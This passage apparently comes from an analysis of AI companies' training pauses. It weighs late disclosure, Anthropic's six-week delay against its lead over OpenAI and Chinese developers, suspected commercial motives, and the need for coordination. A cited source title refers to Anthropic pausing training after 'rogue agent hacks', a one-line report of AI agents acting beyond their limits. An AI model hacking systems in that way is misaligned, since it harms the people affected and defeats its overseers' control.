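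Most of these pauses could not have encouraged rivals to join in, because the companies disclosed them late. OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause after it had ended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause, and by then most of its training had resumed. A company that wants others to match its pause should announce the pause and its conditions at the start, as Anthropic partly did in November.

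Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic is giving up nearly half of a typical lead. He estimates that Chinese developers are usually six to 12 months behind, so the same delay uses between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead. The delay is therefore a smaller risk to Anthropic's position against China than against OpenAI. Anthropic also has its November models to sell, so it may not lose much business until their successor arrives late.

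Amodei has another reason to accept losing part of Anthropic's lead. He thinks the company's example influences rivals most when it is ahead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If so, giving up some of the lead reduces Anthropic's influence but may also slow its rivals a little. Mowshowitz uses the same concession against him, since a company that can set a good example from second place has less excuse for racing to be first.

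Siegler lists other motives that cynics suspect, including shutting out competitors, controlling costs before a stock market listing and a shortage of computing power. A company that lacked the chips to train its next model would lose nothing by waiting. But a chip shortage does not easily explain moving more than 100 people, some of them senior technical leaders, because it would not require the move. An embedded evaluator could settle this by checking whether Anthropic had the computing power to start in November.

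A company that can accept a six-week delay once may not be able to accept one for every model. If its rivals never slowed down, a company three months ahead would lose almost all of its lead in two such delays. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between putting safety before speed inside one company and slowing the whole field, which it says needs verifiable coordination between governments and industry.
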